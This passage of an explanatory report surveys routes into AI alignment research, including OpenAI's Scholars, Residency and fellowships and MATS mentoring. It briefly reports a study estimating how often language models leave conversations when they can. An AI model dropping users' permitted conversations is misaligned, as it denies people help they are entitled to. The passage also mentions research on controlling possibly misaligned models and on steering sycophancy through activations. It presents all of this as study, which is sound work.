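The network then scores every possible answer c by cos(w(a + b − c)), which is largest when c is correct. It does this for several values of k and adds the scores, so the correct answer stands out.

Once they knew the algorithm, Nanda and colleagues could measure how much of it the network had built at each point in training. They found that the network first memorizes the examples, then gradually builds the general method while still relying on memory, and finally discards what it memorized. The sudden improvement comes in this last phase. According to the summary in *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023), the parts responsible for grokking arise before the test scores jump.

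This matters for safety because an AI system might also seem to gain a dangerous ability overnight. If the algorithm behind that ability forms gradually, researchers who look inside the network could get some warning. But Nanda and colleagues had to understand the finished algorithm before they could track how it formed, and nobody yet understands most of what a large language model does at that level. Even with clock arithmetic, a team at MIT that trained many such networks could identify the algorithm in only about 40 percent of cases, Quanta Magazine reported.

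Researchers still use Power's setup. Vikrant Varma, a research engineer at DeepMind, discussed an explanation of grokking on AXRP (2024), a podcast about AI safety research. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) calls grokking "a key testbed for mechanistic interpretability" and explains how a network learns to multiply in clock arithmetic. The network uses discrete logarithms to turn multiplication into addition, as ordinary logarithms do for ordinary numbers. Power and colleagues had pointed out in 2022 that the two tasks would be identical for the network except for the names of the symbols.

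Power therefore has two of the four marks, a lead-authored paper and extensive use of it by others. The paper was about how networks generalize and contained no claims about alignment. Other researchers used it in safety research. Power did the work as an OpenAI employee, after the Scholars program had ended.

### Safety projects in the last class

OpenAI (2021) listed AI safety among the topics that the last class had explored, along with scaling laws, generative modeling and several others. Three of the projects or topics had a clear connection to alignment:

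- Summarization from human feedback. In the method that OpenAI's *Learning to summarize with human feedback* describes, people compare summaries, a second model learns to predict which one they will prefer, and the summarizing model then trains to score well with that second model. This was an early use of a technique that labs now rely on to make models do what people want.
- Steering between behaviors. Tyna Eloundou took data that mixed the behavior of several experts and built what Eloundou, in *Tyna &lt;&gt; AI*, calls a "somewhat primitive" framework for steering a model toward one kind of behavior or another.
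- Feedback loops. Danielle Ensign studied what happens when a model trains on its own earlier outputs, a question that *Lenses on Analysis of Opinion Spread* (2021) connects to the way opinions spread among people.

Two projects from the year before were also close to safety research. Jorge Orbay tried to measure the interpretability of models trained on a video game, and Pamela Mishkin worked on adversarial inputs to language models.

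Eloundou joined OpenAI's technical staff. Ensign reached alignment research more slowly, and through other organisations. *Danielle Ensign*, a profile at the safety research nonprofit FAR.AI, lists a 2024 paper that partly reverse-engineered how a language model called Mamba does one simple task. A year later Ensign was in the Anthropic Fellows Program and was lead author of *The LLM Has Left The Chat* (Ensign, Sleight and Fish, 2025), a study of whether language models leave a conversation when they have the option. It estimated that they would do so in between 0.06 and 7 percent of real conversations, depending on the model and on how it could leave. Four years after finishing one lab's program for newcomers, Ensign was in another. The six months as a Scholar may have helped, but they evidently did not establish Ensign in the field.

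### How well a deep-learning program served alignment

The selection criteria for Scholars did not mention alignment or the risks of advanced AI. By contrast, a fellowship that Open Philanthropy ran at the same time chose its 2021 fellows partly for their interest in making the large-scale, long-term effects of AI a central focus of their research. It selected four doctoral students in machine learning from 397 applicants and gave them about $1 million over five years. Its fellows were likely to care about safety from the start, but they also had to be on the academic route already, and Rhodes and Kim were not.

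At least four of the roughly 32 Scholars (Ward, Power, Ndousse and Ensign) went on to do alignment research or work that alignment researchers have used, and there may well be others. This is a respectable side effect for a program that set out to make deep learning more diverse, but Scholars who wanted to work on alignment had to arrive with that interest or pick it up from the people they met. The program was more useful as a way into OpenAI, where newcomers could learn from experienced researchers and ask to join the Alignment team if it had a place. Ward joined the team this way, but only after a second program.

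## The OpenAI Residency and the OpenAI Safety Fellowship

OpenAI's first class of residents started in April 2022, on full salaries. Each resident spends six months working on the projects of one of the company's research teams, so a good resident becomes known to colleagues who can hire them. In 2026 OpenAI opened the OpenAI Safety Fellowship for people who stay outside the company. Fellows do safety research under an OpenAI mentor and are expected to produce a paper, benchmark or dataset, which people who don't know them can judge. OpenAI had already tried funding outsiders in late 2023, through a fellowship for graduate students, but it dissolved the team responsible within months.

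### Six months on staff

When OpenAI announced the Residency, it said it was moving away from a curriculum and towards work on active projects. Software engineers could apply for one track, which led to engineering jobs. The other was a research track for people with a record of achievement in another field, such as mathematics, physics or neuroscience.

Jackie Hehir, who ran the program, described it at an August 2024 information session that OpenAI (2025) later posted online. Each resident has a mentor, and the two work very closely for the first 60 to 90 days. The resident starts with a small project and then takes on one that is very important to the team. Mentors help residents avoid dead ends but do not assign daily tasks. Residents present their work halfway through and at the end.

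Hart Andrin, a former resident who had studied mathematics and worked at hedge funds, used a published OpenAI paper to show what a typical project involves. When a language model solves a math problem in steps, researchers can train a second model to judge whether each step is correct. The first model then tries the problem several times, and the researchers choose the attempt the second model rates highest. A resident on such a project would collect the data, train the judging model, investigate odd results and design the next version.

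The salary was $210,000 a year, or $105,000 for the six months, plus benefits and help with moving to San Francisco. Lazarus (2025), in *OpenAI is betting millions on building AI talent from the ground up*, called this a bargain for OpenAI at a time when some companies were offering nine-figure bonuses to established researchers. The salary was far more than a doctoral student earns, so a newcomer with a family or debts could afford to change fields.

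Hehir expected to hire a little over 30 residents in 2024 and said 10 to 20 were usually in the residency at once. The last class of OpenAI Scholars had only nine members. But OpenAI had grown too, and by 2024 its research organisation had a couple of hundred people.

### How OpenAI chose residents

Residents needed no degree and no minimum work experience. OpenAI ignored these usual signals, in Spence's terms, and paid for its own test. It tested applicants on programming and on the mathematics behind machine learning, mainly linear algebra, statistics and probability, and did not expect deep knowledge of machine learning itself. Hehir said the technical bar was as high as for permanent staff, "just a different bar". The standard interviews would mostly have selected people already in the field.

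The test was demanding, and applicants needed work to show before they reached it. Hehir looked for public code, an online research portfolio, recent publications or talks. OpenAI mostly wanted researchers who were somewhat established elsewhere, although it had also hired professional poker players for their grasp of statistics. Other interviews covered the company's mission. Applicants who failed a technical test got no individual feedback, so they had to guess what to work on before trying again.

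Residents also had to be free to start within about 60 to 100 days of the advertisement. OpenAI did not let them stay enrolled in a degree, and academics had to take formal leave. This made the Residency an alternative to a doctorate, as Hehir intended, but a doctoral student had to interrupt the degree for a job that might end after six months.

For the next intake, OpenAI's *Residency 2026* described a broader mix of people, including startup founders, self-taught engineers and winners of mathematical or programming contests. The company said it valued "trajectory over any particular archetype", but applicants still had to be extremely proficient programmers. They would take multiple technical assessments over several weeks, with interviews starting as early as January 2026.

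### The chance of a permanent job

In 2024, Hehir said that a very high share of residents moved into permanent jobs. The share was not 100 percent, and OpenAI did not want it to be, because the company chose some residents as calculated risks. Residents did not compete with one another for a limited number of places. Everyone who had received an offer had accepted it.

A year later, OpenAI told applicants on its Residency page that it made full-time offers to residents who performed well. Lazarus reported in July 2025 that nearly every resident who performed well got one. This does not show what share of all residents got offers, because OpenAI decides who has performed well. If managers simply make offers to the residents they think did well, the statement would be true whether OpenAI kept nine residents in ten or only three. OpenAI does not appear to have published the conversion rate.

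In the 2026 posting, OpenAI said only that some residents "may be considered" for full-time roles, depending on their performance and on business needs. So a resident could now do well and still leave without an offer. OpenAI may have started keeping fewer people, or little may have changed, since recruiters usually promise less in a formal job advertisement than program managers do when speaking to an audience. Nobody outside the company can tell which without knowing the share of residents hired each year.

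The change matters most to residents who have to look for work elsewhere. They can put OpenAI on their CV and ask a mentor for a reference. But Hehir described much of the company's research as extremely confidential, and a resident may leave without a paper or any code to show. Another lab would then have to rely on OpenAI's reputation and the mentor's reference.

### Residents and alignment

In the 2026 posting, OpenAI asked applicants for "motivation to discover AI breakthroughs" and did not list an interest in safety among its criteria. A resident could still work on alignment if the right team had room, but teams did not always have room. Hehir asked candidates what excited them, mentioned safety as one possible answer, and looked for a team that suited their skills. Andrin said it would have been impossible to prefer one team to another before joining, because outsiders did not know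 what the teams did.

OpenAI does not appear to have said how many residents joined its safety teams. On its page, it quoted two former residents with different backgrounds. Dan Mossing came from biology and called the work "the most fundamental, impactful, and fun research I've ever done". Tyna Eloundou, who had already been a Scholar and so went through two OpenAI programs, as Ward and McLeavey had, praised the Residency for its mentoring and for teaching a bold but methodical way of working. Neither quotation mentions a safety project, so they are evidence that OpenAI could turn a biologist into an AI researcher, but not that the Residency trained people for alignment.

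Some residents may have worked on alignment problems without joining a safety team. In Andrin's example, one model checks another's reasoning. This is close to scalable oversight, which uses AI systems to help people evaluate other AI systems' output on tasks too hard for people to check alone.

By 2024 some former residents were managers, and many were mentoring new residents. Being asked to mentor is a weaker mark of recognition than an outside invitation, because OpenAI had also trained and hired the mentors. Hehir thought they were good at mentoring partly because they remembered how anxious a resident feels when an experiment fails.

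### The Superalignment fellowships

Scalable oversight was a main interest of OpenAI's Superalignment team, which the company announced in mid-2023 to work on controlling AI systems much smarter than people. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, led the team with Jan Leike, who had been on DeepMind's safety team in 2018. OpenAI promised the team 20 percent of its computing power over four years.

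In December 2023 OpenAI also offered outsiders money through a $10 million program, described in its *Superalignment Fast Grants* and run in partnership with Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google. At least half of the money came from Schmidt's philanthropic organisation, according to a comment on the forum post *OpenAI's Superalignment team has opened Fast Grants*. University labs, nonprofits and individuals could apply for between $100,000 and $2 million. Graduate students could apply for a one-year Superalignment Fellowship worth $150,000, half as a stipend and half for computing and research costs.

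OpenAI did not require applicants to have experience in alignment and was actively looking for people new to it. It suggested topics such as interpretability and weak-to-strong generalization, the study of how a strong model can learn the right thing from a weaker supervisor. But the fellowship was only for people already in graduate school. OpenAI offered them money to work on alignment and did not mention mentors in its announcement, so their training would still have to come mainly from their universities. This was a sensible way to draw existing researchers into alignment, but it could not help people who had been unable to get into a graduate program.

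Sutskever and Leike left in May 2024 and OpenAI dissolved the team, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI launched a safety fellowship* (2026). Leike wrote on leaving that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". OpenAI had announced the fellowships only five months earlier, so no student could have finished a full year. Students could continue their research at their universities, but the two people whose recommendation would have counted most in alignment no longer worked at OpenAI. Students who depend on a company for standing risk losing support in this way. University departments also lose professors, but they seldom close within a year of admitting a student.

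### The Safety Fellowship

OpenAI (2026) announced the Safety Fellowship on April 6, 2026, as a pilot running from September 14, 2026, to February 5, 2027. It invited researchers, engineers and practitioners from fields including computer science, social science and cybersecurity to work on topics such as safety evaluation, the oversight of AI agents and the most serious kinds of misuse. Fellows have desks at Constellation, a Berkeley nonprofit that hosts AI safety researchers. Constellation's staff also support its own fellowship and Anthropic's. Fellows can work remotely, but OpenAI prefers that they work in Berkeley because its mentors are nearby in San Francisco.

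Scholars World, a scholarship site, reports from the application form that fellows get $3,850 a week, and up to about $15,000 a month for computing. Exame's *OpenAI lança programa de bolsas para engenheiros e pesquisadores* (2026) gives the same figures. Over 21 weeks the stipend comes to about $81,000, equivalent to around $200,000 a year, which is nearly as much as a resident's salary. A larger difference is that OpenAI designed the Residency as a route to a permanent job, while its announcement of the Fellowship offered no such route.

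The form named 16 potential mentors from OpenAI's safety and alignment teams. Some also supervise newcomers elsewhere; Gabriel Wu, for example, is listed as a mentor on MATS's *OpenAI Safety Team* page. After months of regular contact, a recommendation from one of these researchers could alone be worth more to a newcomer than the stipend.

Fellows do not get access to OpenAI's internal systems. They work mainly with models that anyone can download and with OpenAI's public developer interfaces. They can therefore study the internals of an open model or test how a released one behaves. They cannot examine an unreleased model or find out which step of OpenAI's training caused a problem, and some of the most important safety questions are about these things.

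The restriction also has an advantage for fellows trying to build a reputation, because other researchers can get the same models and repeat or extend their experiments. Outsiders could not check a result that depended on OpenAI's private systems. Residents have better access to those systems but much less public work to show.

### References before tests

OpenAI said that it prioritized research ability, technical judgment and execution over specific credentials. According to the form, applicants to the Safety Fellowship did not need a doctorate, machine learning publications or machine learning experience, though previous research experience was among the signs of a good fit. cleverhack's *AI Research & AI Safety Programs Map* (2026) reports that most programs of this kind require neither a doctorate nor machine learning publications.

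But applicants did need references. According to the form, OpenAI would first review the application and references, then give technical assessments and interviews, and finally arrange a live interview with possible mentors. An excellent programmer whom nobody in research could vouch for might therefore be rejected before taking any tests.

Help Net Security's *OpenAI opens applications for an external AI safety research fellowship* reported that applicants to the OpenAI Safety Fellowship needed letters of reference, but OpenAI's own page asked for "reference contacts", so the exact requirement is a little unclear. Referees have to spend time writing letters, but may never be contacted if only their details are requested. Constellation asks for at least two references for its Astra fellowship. All of these requirements mean that applicants need to know people who have seen them work and are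 willing to say so.

This is easy for a physicist with a doctorate, who has a supervisor and probably several co-authors. A self-taught engineer may have only a manager, who can describe the engineer's code but has never seen them choose a research question or interpret a surprising result. Even an academic reference may not help much if OpenAI, like the employers in Teichman's interviews for MATS, mainly trusts safety researchers it knows. Applicants who had already worked with someone in the field, perhaps in an earlier program, would then have the best chance.

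Before applying, a newcomer without contacts could finish a small research project with someone who would later serve as a referee. The referee need not be famous, but should be able to describe what the applicant did when an experiment failed. Such a project takes months, and is harder for people who live far from any AI safety researchers.

The Residency looks more open than the fellowship to applicants without references. In its 2026 Residency posting, OpenAI asked for evidence of achievement and did not mention references. Hehir had recommended public code, which people can write alone. The Residency's programming tests may well have been harder, but a newcomer could practise for them without knowing anyone.

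OpenAI was due to notify successful applicants by July 25. It does not appear to have published the fellows' names or the number of applicants by early December, when the program was more than half over, so outsiders can't check how many fellows lack a doctorate or whether most came from other safety programs.

The Safety Fellowship had a reputation before it had produced any results. *How to properly reject AI safety fellowship applicants*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, sorts programs by how much preparation they demand and puts the Safety Fellowship in the top group, along with MATS and the Anthropic Fellows Program. The writer acknowledged that the placings were somewhat impressionistic and last updated the post on September 9, five days before the first fellows were due to start. The ranking can therefore only have been based on OpenAI's name, the terms of the offer and the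 expected competition for places. Fellows could benefit from that reputation before they had learned or produced anything in the program.

### The timing of the announcement

OpenAI posted its announcement on social media on April 6, hours after The New Yorker published an investigation of the company by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz. According to The Next Web, they reported that OpenAI had dissolved its Superalignment and AGI-readiness teams and no longer listed safety among its most significant activities in its IRS filings. When they asked to speak to researchers working on existential safety, meaning preventing threats to human survival, an OpenAI representative replied, "What do you mean by existential safety? That's not, like ..."

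Farrow pointed out the timing on social media. The Next Web reported that OpenAI had not publicly responded to the investigation's specific claims.

The timing alone can't confirm or rule out the suspicion that OpenAI announced the fellowship to draw attention away from the article. The program already had dates, a host and an open application form, so OpenAI is very unlikely to have put it together that morning. But the company knew that the journalists were asking about its safety work, and it could have chosen the announcement date with the article in mind.

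OpenAI's closure of its safety teams is a stronger basis for criticism. It dissolved the AGI-readiness team in October 2024, when the team's leader, Miles Brundage, left. In February 2026 it disbanded the 16-month-old Mission Alignment team, which The Next Web describes as the successor to Superalignment. Two months later it was offering to pay outsiders for safety research. The list of 16 mentors shows that OpenAI still had safety researchers, so the fellowship did not replace all of its internal work. But outsiders without access to unreleased models could not do the work of an internal team.

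Fellows also could not decide how OpenAI used their findings. Waters (2026), in *OpenAI Launches Safety Fellowship to Fund External AI Research*, noted that fellows in such programs usually have no direct authority over product releases, and that OpenAI had not explained how it would use the results in its decisions. A fellow can tell a mentor about a problem and publish the result. A resident would not normally have authority over releases either, but a resident on a safety team would at least work alongside people who could raise a problem before a release.

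## Lab researchers as mentors in MATS

MATS is the main program outside the labs in which lab researchers train newcomers to alignment. Fellows work for about twelve weeks under a mentor, who often comes from a lab. Applying to MATS can reach possible sponsors at several labs, whereas applying to the OpenAI Residency reaches only OpenAI's staff. The mentor heavily influences what a fellow gains, and two of the best-known mentors, Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind and Ethan Perez of Anthropic, look for rather different things in a newcomer.

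### From one mentor to a hundred

MATS began in late 2021 as a six-week trial with one mentor, Evan Hubinger, then a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. The Stanford Existential Risks Initiative (SERI) ran the trial with him. SERI asked the mentors of an introductory AI safety course to name promising participants, and interviewed them. Those it picked spent ten paid hours a week on Hubinger's reading list, and each explained and extended a piece of earlier alignment research he had selected. SERI planned to post the 10 to 15 results on LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, where alignment researchers discuss their work. Readers could comment, and researchers Hubinger knew could offer to mentor a writer they liked. But Hubinger alone judged who would go on to two months of original research.

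The trial was for alignment theory, which SERI described as reasoning about alignment from first principles instead of running experiments. By October 2022 SERI had seventeen mentors, including Hubinger, Nanda and DeepMind's Victoria Krakovna, and individual mentors set questions for applicants to answer. Hubinger moved to Anthropic soon afterward. As more mentors joined, theory became a small part of the program. In winter 2024–25, only 10 of the 77 participants were in the track that included agent foundations, the mathematical study of what agents are and how to align them. Most of the others worked in areas where researchers experiment on existing models, and labs were hiring for the same kind of work.

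The summer 2026 round was the largest so far, with 120 fellows and 100 mentors, according to MATS's *Summer 2026*. That autumn MATS added a third round to its year.

Philanthropists paid for this growth. Open Philanthropy gave $195,000 for the first full program through the nonprofit Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative. It gave $1,008,127 for the second cohort, according to its *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative SERI MATS Program*, and another $2,047,268 for the third. MATS has since become an independent charity. For 2024, it thanked Open Philanthropy, the Foresight Institute, the Survival and Flourishing Fund, the Long-Term Future Fund and several individuals. None of the donors it named was a lab. The labs contribute their researchers' time, and in return those researchers can observe possible recruits for months while donors pay the stipends.

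### Twelve weeks and an extension

For the winter 2027 round, from January to April, MATS offers a stipend of $6,400 a month and up to $16,000 a month for computing in technical subjects. It also pays for housing, meals and travel. The stipend is a little over a third of what an OpenAI resident earned, though the resident had to pay San Francisco rents.

Each fellow joins a stream, which is one mentor or a group of mentors with their own projects. MATS groups the streams into seven tracks, from experimental research and theory to policy and biosecurity. According to MATS, people first apply to a track, and those who want to do experimental research then take one or two tests of technical skill and research taste. Those who pass apply to particular streams, where mentors rank them, often after an interview or another test. MATS makes the final match using both the mentors' and the applicants'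 rankings. Applicants must name two referees, but MATS contacts them only about selected candidates, so a person without famous referees can at least reach the tests.

Fellows meet their mentor for at least an hour a week and exchange messages in between. Most also meet weekly with a research manager, a MATS staff member who helps them plan the project and get past obstacles. Fellows usually submit a research plan halfway through the program and present their results at a symposium at the end.

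Twelve weeks is seldom enough to finish a paper, so most fellows apply for an extension of six to twelve months. MATS says that more than 80 percent of those who apply get one. The extension used to be shorter and harder to arrange. In spring 2024 it lasted four months, and applicants needed their mentor's endorsement, money from an outside funder and a research plan that MATS alumni and other reviewers thought good. MATS accepted 36 of 50 applicants, and about three-quarters of those accepted published something, counting blog posts and code as well as papers. Sara Price, a participant, called the extension the most valuable part of MATS because it left more time to explore independently and to work with people from other streams.

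Participants found it harder to get jobs than to publish. Of the 18 participants MATS questioned about five months after the extension ended, three were unemployed. Most participants had wanted to join a frontier lab, but MATS found no clear case of anyone who had planned to do so and succeeded. One person had joined a lab in a technical role outside safety. MATS attributed the failures partly to weak backup plans and gaps in technical skill and research experience, and thought it should have offered more career coaching.

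The group was small, and five months is a short time to judge a career. Price now leads alignment training at Anthropic and mentors MATS fellows there. Still, the survey is evidence against the idea that a lab mentor and a finished paper lead quickly to a lab job.

### What MATS reports about its alumni

When MATS advertised its summer 2026 round, it reported 446 fellows in four years and said that about 80 percent of its alumni worked directly in AI safety or security. By August 2026 it counted 631 alumni and said that 75 percent of those who had finished before 2026 did such work. These figures are self-reported, and the later percentage includes people who finished in 2025, whom MATS had left out when it gave the 80 percent figure in autumn 2025. The fall may only mean that recent alumni were still looking for work, but it could also mean that training programs have grown faster than the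 number of jobs.

Working in AI safety can also take several forms. In the group that MATS followed up after the 2024 extension, a third were doing independent research and 22 percent were doing a doctorate. An independent researcher may have no employer and depend on short-term grants. In autumn 2025 MATS said that more than 200 alumni were at organisations including Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI, the UK's AI Security Institute and the research nonprofit METR, but it did not say how many were at the labs.

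Some alumni had not followed the usual academic path. Quentin Feuillade-Montixi, who told MATS about having "no academic background", went on to help METR evaluate GPT-4 before its release and then founded companies. Others used the program to meet colleagues. About a tenth of alumni have co-founded an AI safety startup, and Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the evaluation company Apollo Research, said the company would almost certainly not exist without MATS, because founders have to know and trust one another first. Hobbhahn already had doctorate-level training in machine learning and so needed contacts in the field more than lessons in research.

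### Neel Nanda's trial by research

Nanda, who has no doctorate, leads Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team, which reverse-engineers neural networks. Nanda selects MATS fellows by asking applicants to do a piece of research.

Applicants choose an interpretability problem, work on it for about 12 hours and at most 20, and send in a write-up with a summary of what they learned. General study beforehand does not count toward the limit. In the best applications, Nanda learns something new, and the applicant has formed a hypothesis, looked for evidence for and against it, and explained the result clearly. Applicants may use AI models as much as they like, because researchers now use such tools and Nanda wants to see how applicants would work as researchers. MATS's general application, by contrast, forbids AI-written answers unless a particular form or test allows them.

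The application task gives Nanda a sample of the work a fellow would do, which makes it a different kind of evidence from education in Spence's model. The sample is small, and Nanda admits that the method is very noisy. The method also favors people who can spare 12 hours or more for an application that will probably fail.

About 32 applicants then enter a paid five-week online trial. For the first three weeks they study part time, decide what to learn and try small projects with one another. For the last two weeks they work full time in pairs on a research sprint, and Nanda chooses about eight people, mainly by the quality of their sprints. Ha (2025), in *Neel Nanda's MATS Summer 2026 Applications Open!*, gave the same numbers for the next round, with the trial in February and March and the research program from June to August.

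Three-quarters of trial participants therefore do not continue with Nanda, who warns that many find the competition stressful. In one recent round, though, five of them found another MATS mentor through the trial, and Nanda helped eight to ten others turn their sprints into papers. Arthur Conmy, a former MATS participant who is now a mentor, interviews people from the sprint whom Nanda cannot take. Good work over two weeks can thus get a newcomer noticed by several researchers.

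The eight who stay spend twelve weeks in person, usually working in pairs, and each pair meets Nanda for an hour and a half every week while writing a paper. By the end, Nanda has followed each fellow's work for about four months in all, and so has the direct knowledge that employers told MATS they valued most. A typical fellow also publishes at least one paper as joint first author at a leading machine-learning conference, where people who have never met Nanda can read it.

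By July 2025 Nanda had mentored 50 junior researchers, seven of whom worked at major AI companies, according to Wiblin. Nanda had supervised more than 30 papers in MATS and 15 at top conferences. MATS's *Neel Nanda* now gives the number of Nanda's MATS fellows as around 60. Seven in 50 is a modest share if the program is seen mainly as a way into a lab, but there are other good destinations. Joseph Bloom, a former Nanda fellow, now heads model transparency at the AI Security Institute and wrote a software package for interpretability research.

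Nanda hired one former fellow, Josh Engels, directly onto the DeepMind team, and Engels now helps supervise new arrivals. One piece of research on Engels's list came out of Nanda's five-week trial. J Rosser and Dohun Lee led the research, and Engels and Nanda supervised it.

### Borrowed judgement and unfinished doctorates

Nanda partly answers the worry that short programs cannot teach what a doctorate does. Research taste takes years to acquire, because a researcher may wait months to learn whether a choice was good, but an experienced researcher can apply it to someone else's project in minutes. So Nanda applies his own to fellows' projects, telling them when to abandon a dead end, what else could explain a result, or which paper they have missed. The fellows do the slow daily work and, with luck, pick up some of his judgement.

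This explains how someone new to interpretability can produce a good conference paper so quickly. It also makes it harder to judge the fellow by the paper, since readers can't tell which decisions were the fellow's. A mentor can explain that in a reference, and the two-week sprint gives some independent evidence because pairs do it largely alone. But a fellow may finish with an impressive paper and still be unable to choose the next problem.

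Nanda also thinks people put too much weight on finishing a doctorate, and in the interview with Wiblin called the belief that one has to finish "completely false". Nanda sees a doctorate as a place to learn, and thinks a student who gets a good research job before finishing has already achieved its purpose. Students can often take a year's leave to try the job first. Nanda was already convinced by Engels's work and persuaded Engels to leave a doctorate in interpretability a few years early.

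The argument is sound but limited, since it concerns the doctoral certificate more than the training. Engels had published several good interpretability papers before working with Nanda, and so already had much of the training a doctorate provides. The argument is less reassuring for someone who never started a doctorate. Nanda also wanted to hire Engels, and acknowledged being biased.

Nanda saw some value in doctorates. Students often have more freedom than employees to pursue an odd idea, and Nanda said that the field still needs people who can set new research agendas. Being left alone for a while can be one of the best ways to learn how to do that. The value of a doctorate also depends heavily on the supervisor. Nanda said that the most famous supervisors are often the worst, because they are too busy to help or have never learned to teach. This is a reason for newcomers to ask prospective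 mentors, at universities and labs alike, how much time they will give them.

### Ethan Perez and fast experiments

Perez leads a team at Anthropic that works on making models resist misuse and on controlling models that might be misaligned. Perez has published the criteria that strong collaborators tend to meet, with a rough weight for each. Speed of implementation counts for 45 percent, and getting things to work for another 25. Choosing the direction of a project counts for 20 percent, split evenly between daily and larger decisions. Clear communication counts for 5 percent, and the last 5 is for things like being a good teammate.

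For Perez, a very good collaborator can discuss an idea one day and report the next whether it worked. Such collaborators produce more results than an hour-long weekly meeting can cover. Perez cares even more about execution in people new to research, because Perez usually chooses the direction for them. Perez is looking for the people MATS calls iterators.

Perez thinks most people could become good or very good by these criteria with 6 to 18 months of deliberate practice, and reports having been slow at implementation six months into research. This is more hopeful than yams and colleagues, who thought the skills took years. The two estimates may not conflict much, since Perez also reports meeting some of the criteria only after five years. Both estimates are longer than a twelve-week program, so a fellow has to do some of the practice before MATS or during the extension.

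Perez's fellows also got resources and contacts they would have struggled to get alone. Dan Valentine, who now works at Anthropic, told MATS that Perez arranged access to more models and a large computing budget, and introduced the fellows to people who became collaborators.

Perez supervised people through both MATS and the Astra Fellowship in the winter of 2023–24, as did Hubinger, Owain Evans and Buck Shlegeris. Constellation, a Berkeley nonprofit, launched Astra in late 2023 and provided fellows with housing, travel and a stipend. Fellows worked in Constellation's office, where they could talk to the safety researchers who regularly worked there. A newcomer could apply to both programs and so have two chances to work with the same mentor, but someone who had made a poor impression on Perez in one program would be judged by Perez again in the other.

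In an interview from that period, Perez described doing many outside collaborations through the two programs. One interviewer, Henry Sleight, was an Astra fellow working with Perez on making models harder to manipulate, and later co-wrote Danielle Ensign's study of language models that leave conversations. Perez also advised junior researchers against following whatever experiment looks promising unless a mentor has given them a good general direction. A reader objected that Perez's own way of choosing projects would produce publications but make little difference to the field. Perez replied that they probably disagreed about whether alignment has a greater shortage of ideas or of people to carry them out.

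Astra has continued, with a round from September 2026 to February 2027. Constellation reports in *Astra Fellowship Empirical Stream* that over 80 percent of the first cohort now have full-time jobs in AI safety. This self-reported figure is close to MATS's, as one might expect since the programs shared several mentors.

Perez's arrangement inside MATS has grown into a shared stream. MATS's *Anthropic* page lists Perez and ten colleagues, who consider every applicant together. At the start of the program, researchers present projects they would like to supervise, and fellows can propose their own. Fellows then have about a week to try out projects before stating their preferences. Whoever presented a project normally becomes its main mentor, and others may join. A fellow can therefore become known to several people at Anthropic and depends less on getting along with any one of them.

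The stream looks for people "who can run a lot of experiments quickly", broadly in line with Perez's criteria. Its fellows usually finish with a paper on which they are first or joint first author, and MATS says they often find long-term jobs at places such as Anthropic, OpenAI and the nonprofit Redwood Research. MATS gives no number, but the claim is much more encouraging than what it found among its extension participants in 2024.

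### Nina Panickssery, from engineer to mentor

Nina Panickssery took part in MATS in summer 2023, with Hubinger, by then at Anthropic, as mentor. The program had 60 participants and 15 mentors that summer, and consisted of four weeks of remote training, eight weeks of research in Berkeley and an optional four-month extension. In *Research*, Panickssery mentions a degree in biomedical engineering at Imperial College London and a job as a software engineer at the payments company Stripe, but no doctorate.

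Panickssery became first author of *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition* (2023), which describes a way to change a language model's behavior without retraining it. As a model processes text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers, called activations. An earlier method took two contrasting prompts, subtracted the activations for one from those for the other, and added the difference while the model was processing new text. A difference taken from one pair also reflects accidents of wording. Panickssery's team used hundreds of pairs and averaged the results:

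v = average of (a⁺ − a⁻)

Here a⁺ is the model's activations when a prompt ends in an answer that shows the behavior, such as flattering the user, and a⁻ is its activations when the same prompt ends in an answer that does not. Averaging tends to cancel out incidental differences and leave the behavior that the pairs have in common. The team then added a multiple of v to the model's activations at every position after the user's prompt. A positive multiple strengthens the behavior and a negative one weakens it. They compared this method with giving the model written instructions and with training it further on examples.

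The co-authors included Hubinger and Alexander Turner, another MATS mentor, who had helped develop the earlier method. Panickssery began with a promising idea and advice from one of the people who knew it best. The paper won an Outstanding Paper Award in 2024 at ACL, the main conference on computational linguistics, according to MATS's *Nina Panickssery*. The award is stronger evidence than Hubinger's approval alone would have been, because the conference had no stake in MATS.

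Panickssery then joined Anthropic as a research scientist. Hubinger worked there and knew the research first-hand, so this resembles Ward's move from OpenAI's programs to its Alignment team. Unlike Ward, Panickssery also had a public, prize-winning paper to show other employers.

At Anthropic, Panickssery has mentored people through MATS, the Anthropic Fellows Program and SPAR, a part-time program that pairs newcomers with safety researchers. Panickssery is the last author on papers led by Christopher Ackerman and Sarah Ball. One of Ackerman's papers, on whether a model can recognise its own writing, appeared at ICLR in 2025. Within about two years, Panickssery had gone from a newcomer who needed a sponsor to supervising other people's conference papers.

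Panickssery now mainly researches pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a language model, and the data used for it. Some of this work is relevant to safety, including a 2025 project on removing dangerous material from the data. But Panickssery's standing in alignment now comes more from past papers and mentoring than from a job title.

Conmy followed a similar path but started with a stronger record, having worked at Redwood Research and co-written a well-known interpretability paper before joining MATS in 2023. Conmy was then one of three joint first authors on a paper with Nanda, and later worked at Google DeepMind. MATS's *Arthur Conmy* now lists Anthropic as the employer. The connection made in MATS may have helped Conmy get the Google DeepMind job, but a researcher with that record might well have got it anyway.

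### How MATS chooses its mentors

More researchers want to mentor than MATS can support. For winter 2024–25, 87 people applied to mentor and hoped to take about 223 participants in total, but MATS had planned for 80. MATS therefore has to decide whose backing newcomers can get. It calls this process a "chain of trust", in which MATS picks advisors, the advisors help it pick mentors, and the mentors pick participants.

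To find advisors, MATS listed about 100 people with experience in the field, invited around 30, and took on the 12 who were available. They came from lab safety teams, research nonprofits, policy institutes and grantmakers. Most rated only mentor applicants in areas they knew. They scored each applicant from 1 to 10, stated how sure they were and whether they had a conflict of interest, and suggested how many participants the applicant should mentor. Nearly every applicant got at least three ratings.

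MATS generally accepted people whose average score was 7 or higher. It also took some with averages between 5 and 7 to widen the range of research, partly because it suspected its advisors shared certain biases. When deciding how many people each returning mentor could take, it also used ratings from former participants and research managers. Those ratings give some weight to teaching, which a research quality score might miss. Fame could also help, as MATS admitted one very prominent researcher who had expressed interest after the list was supposed to be final.

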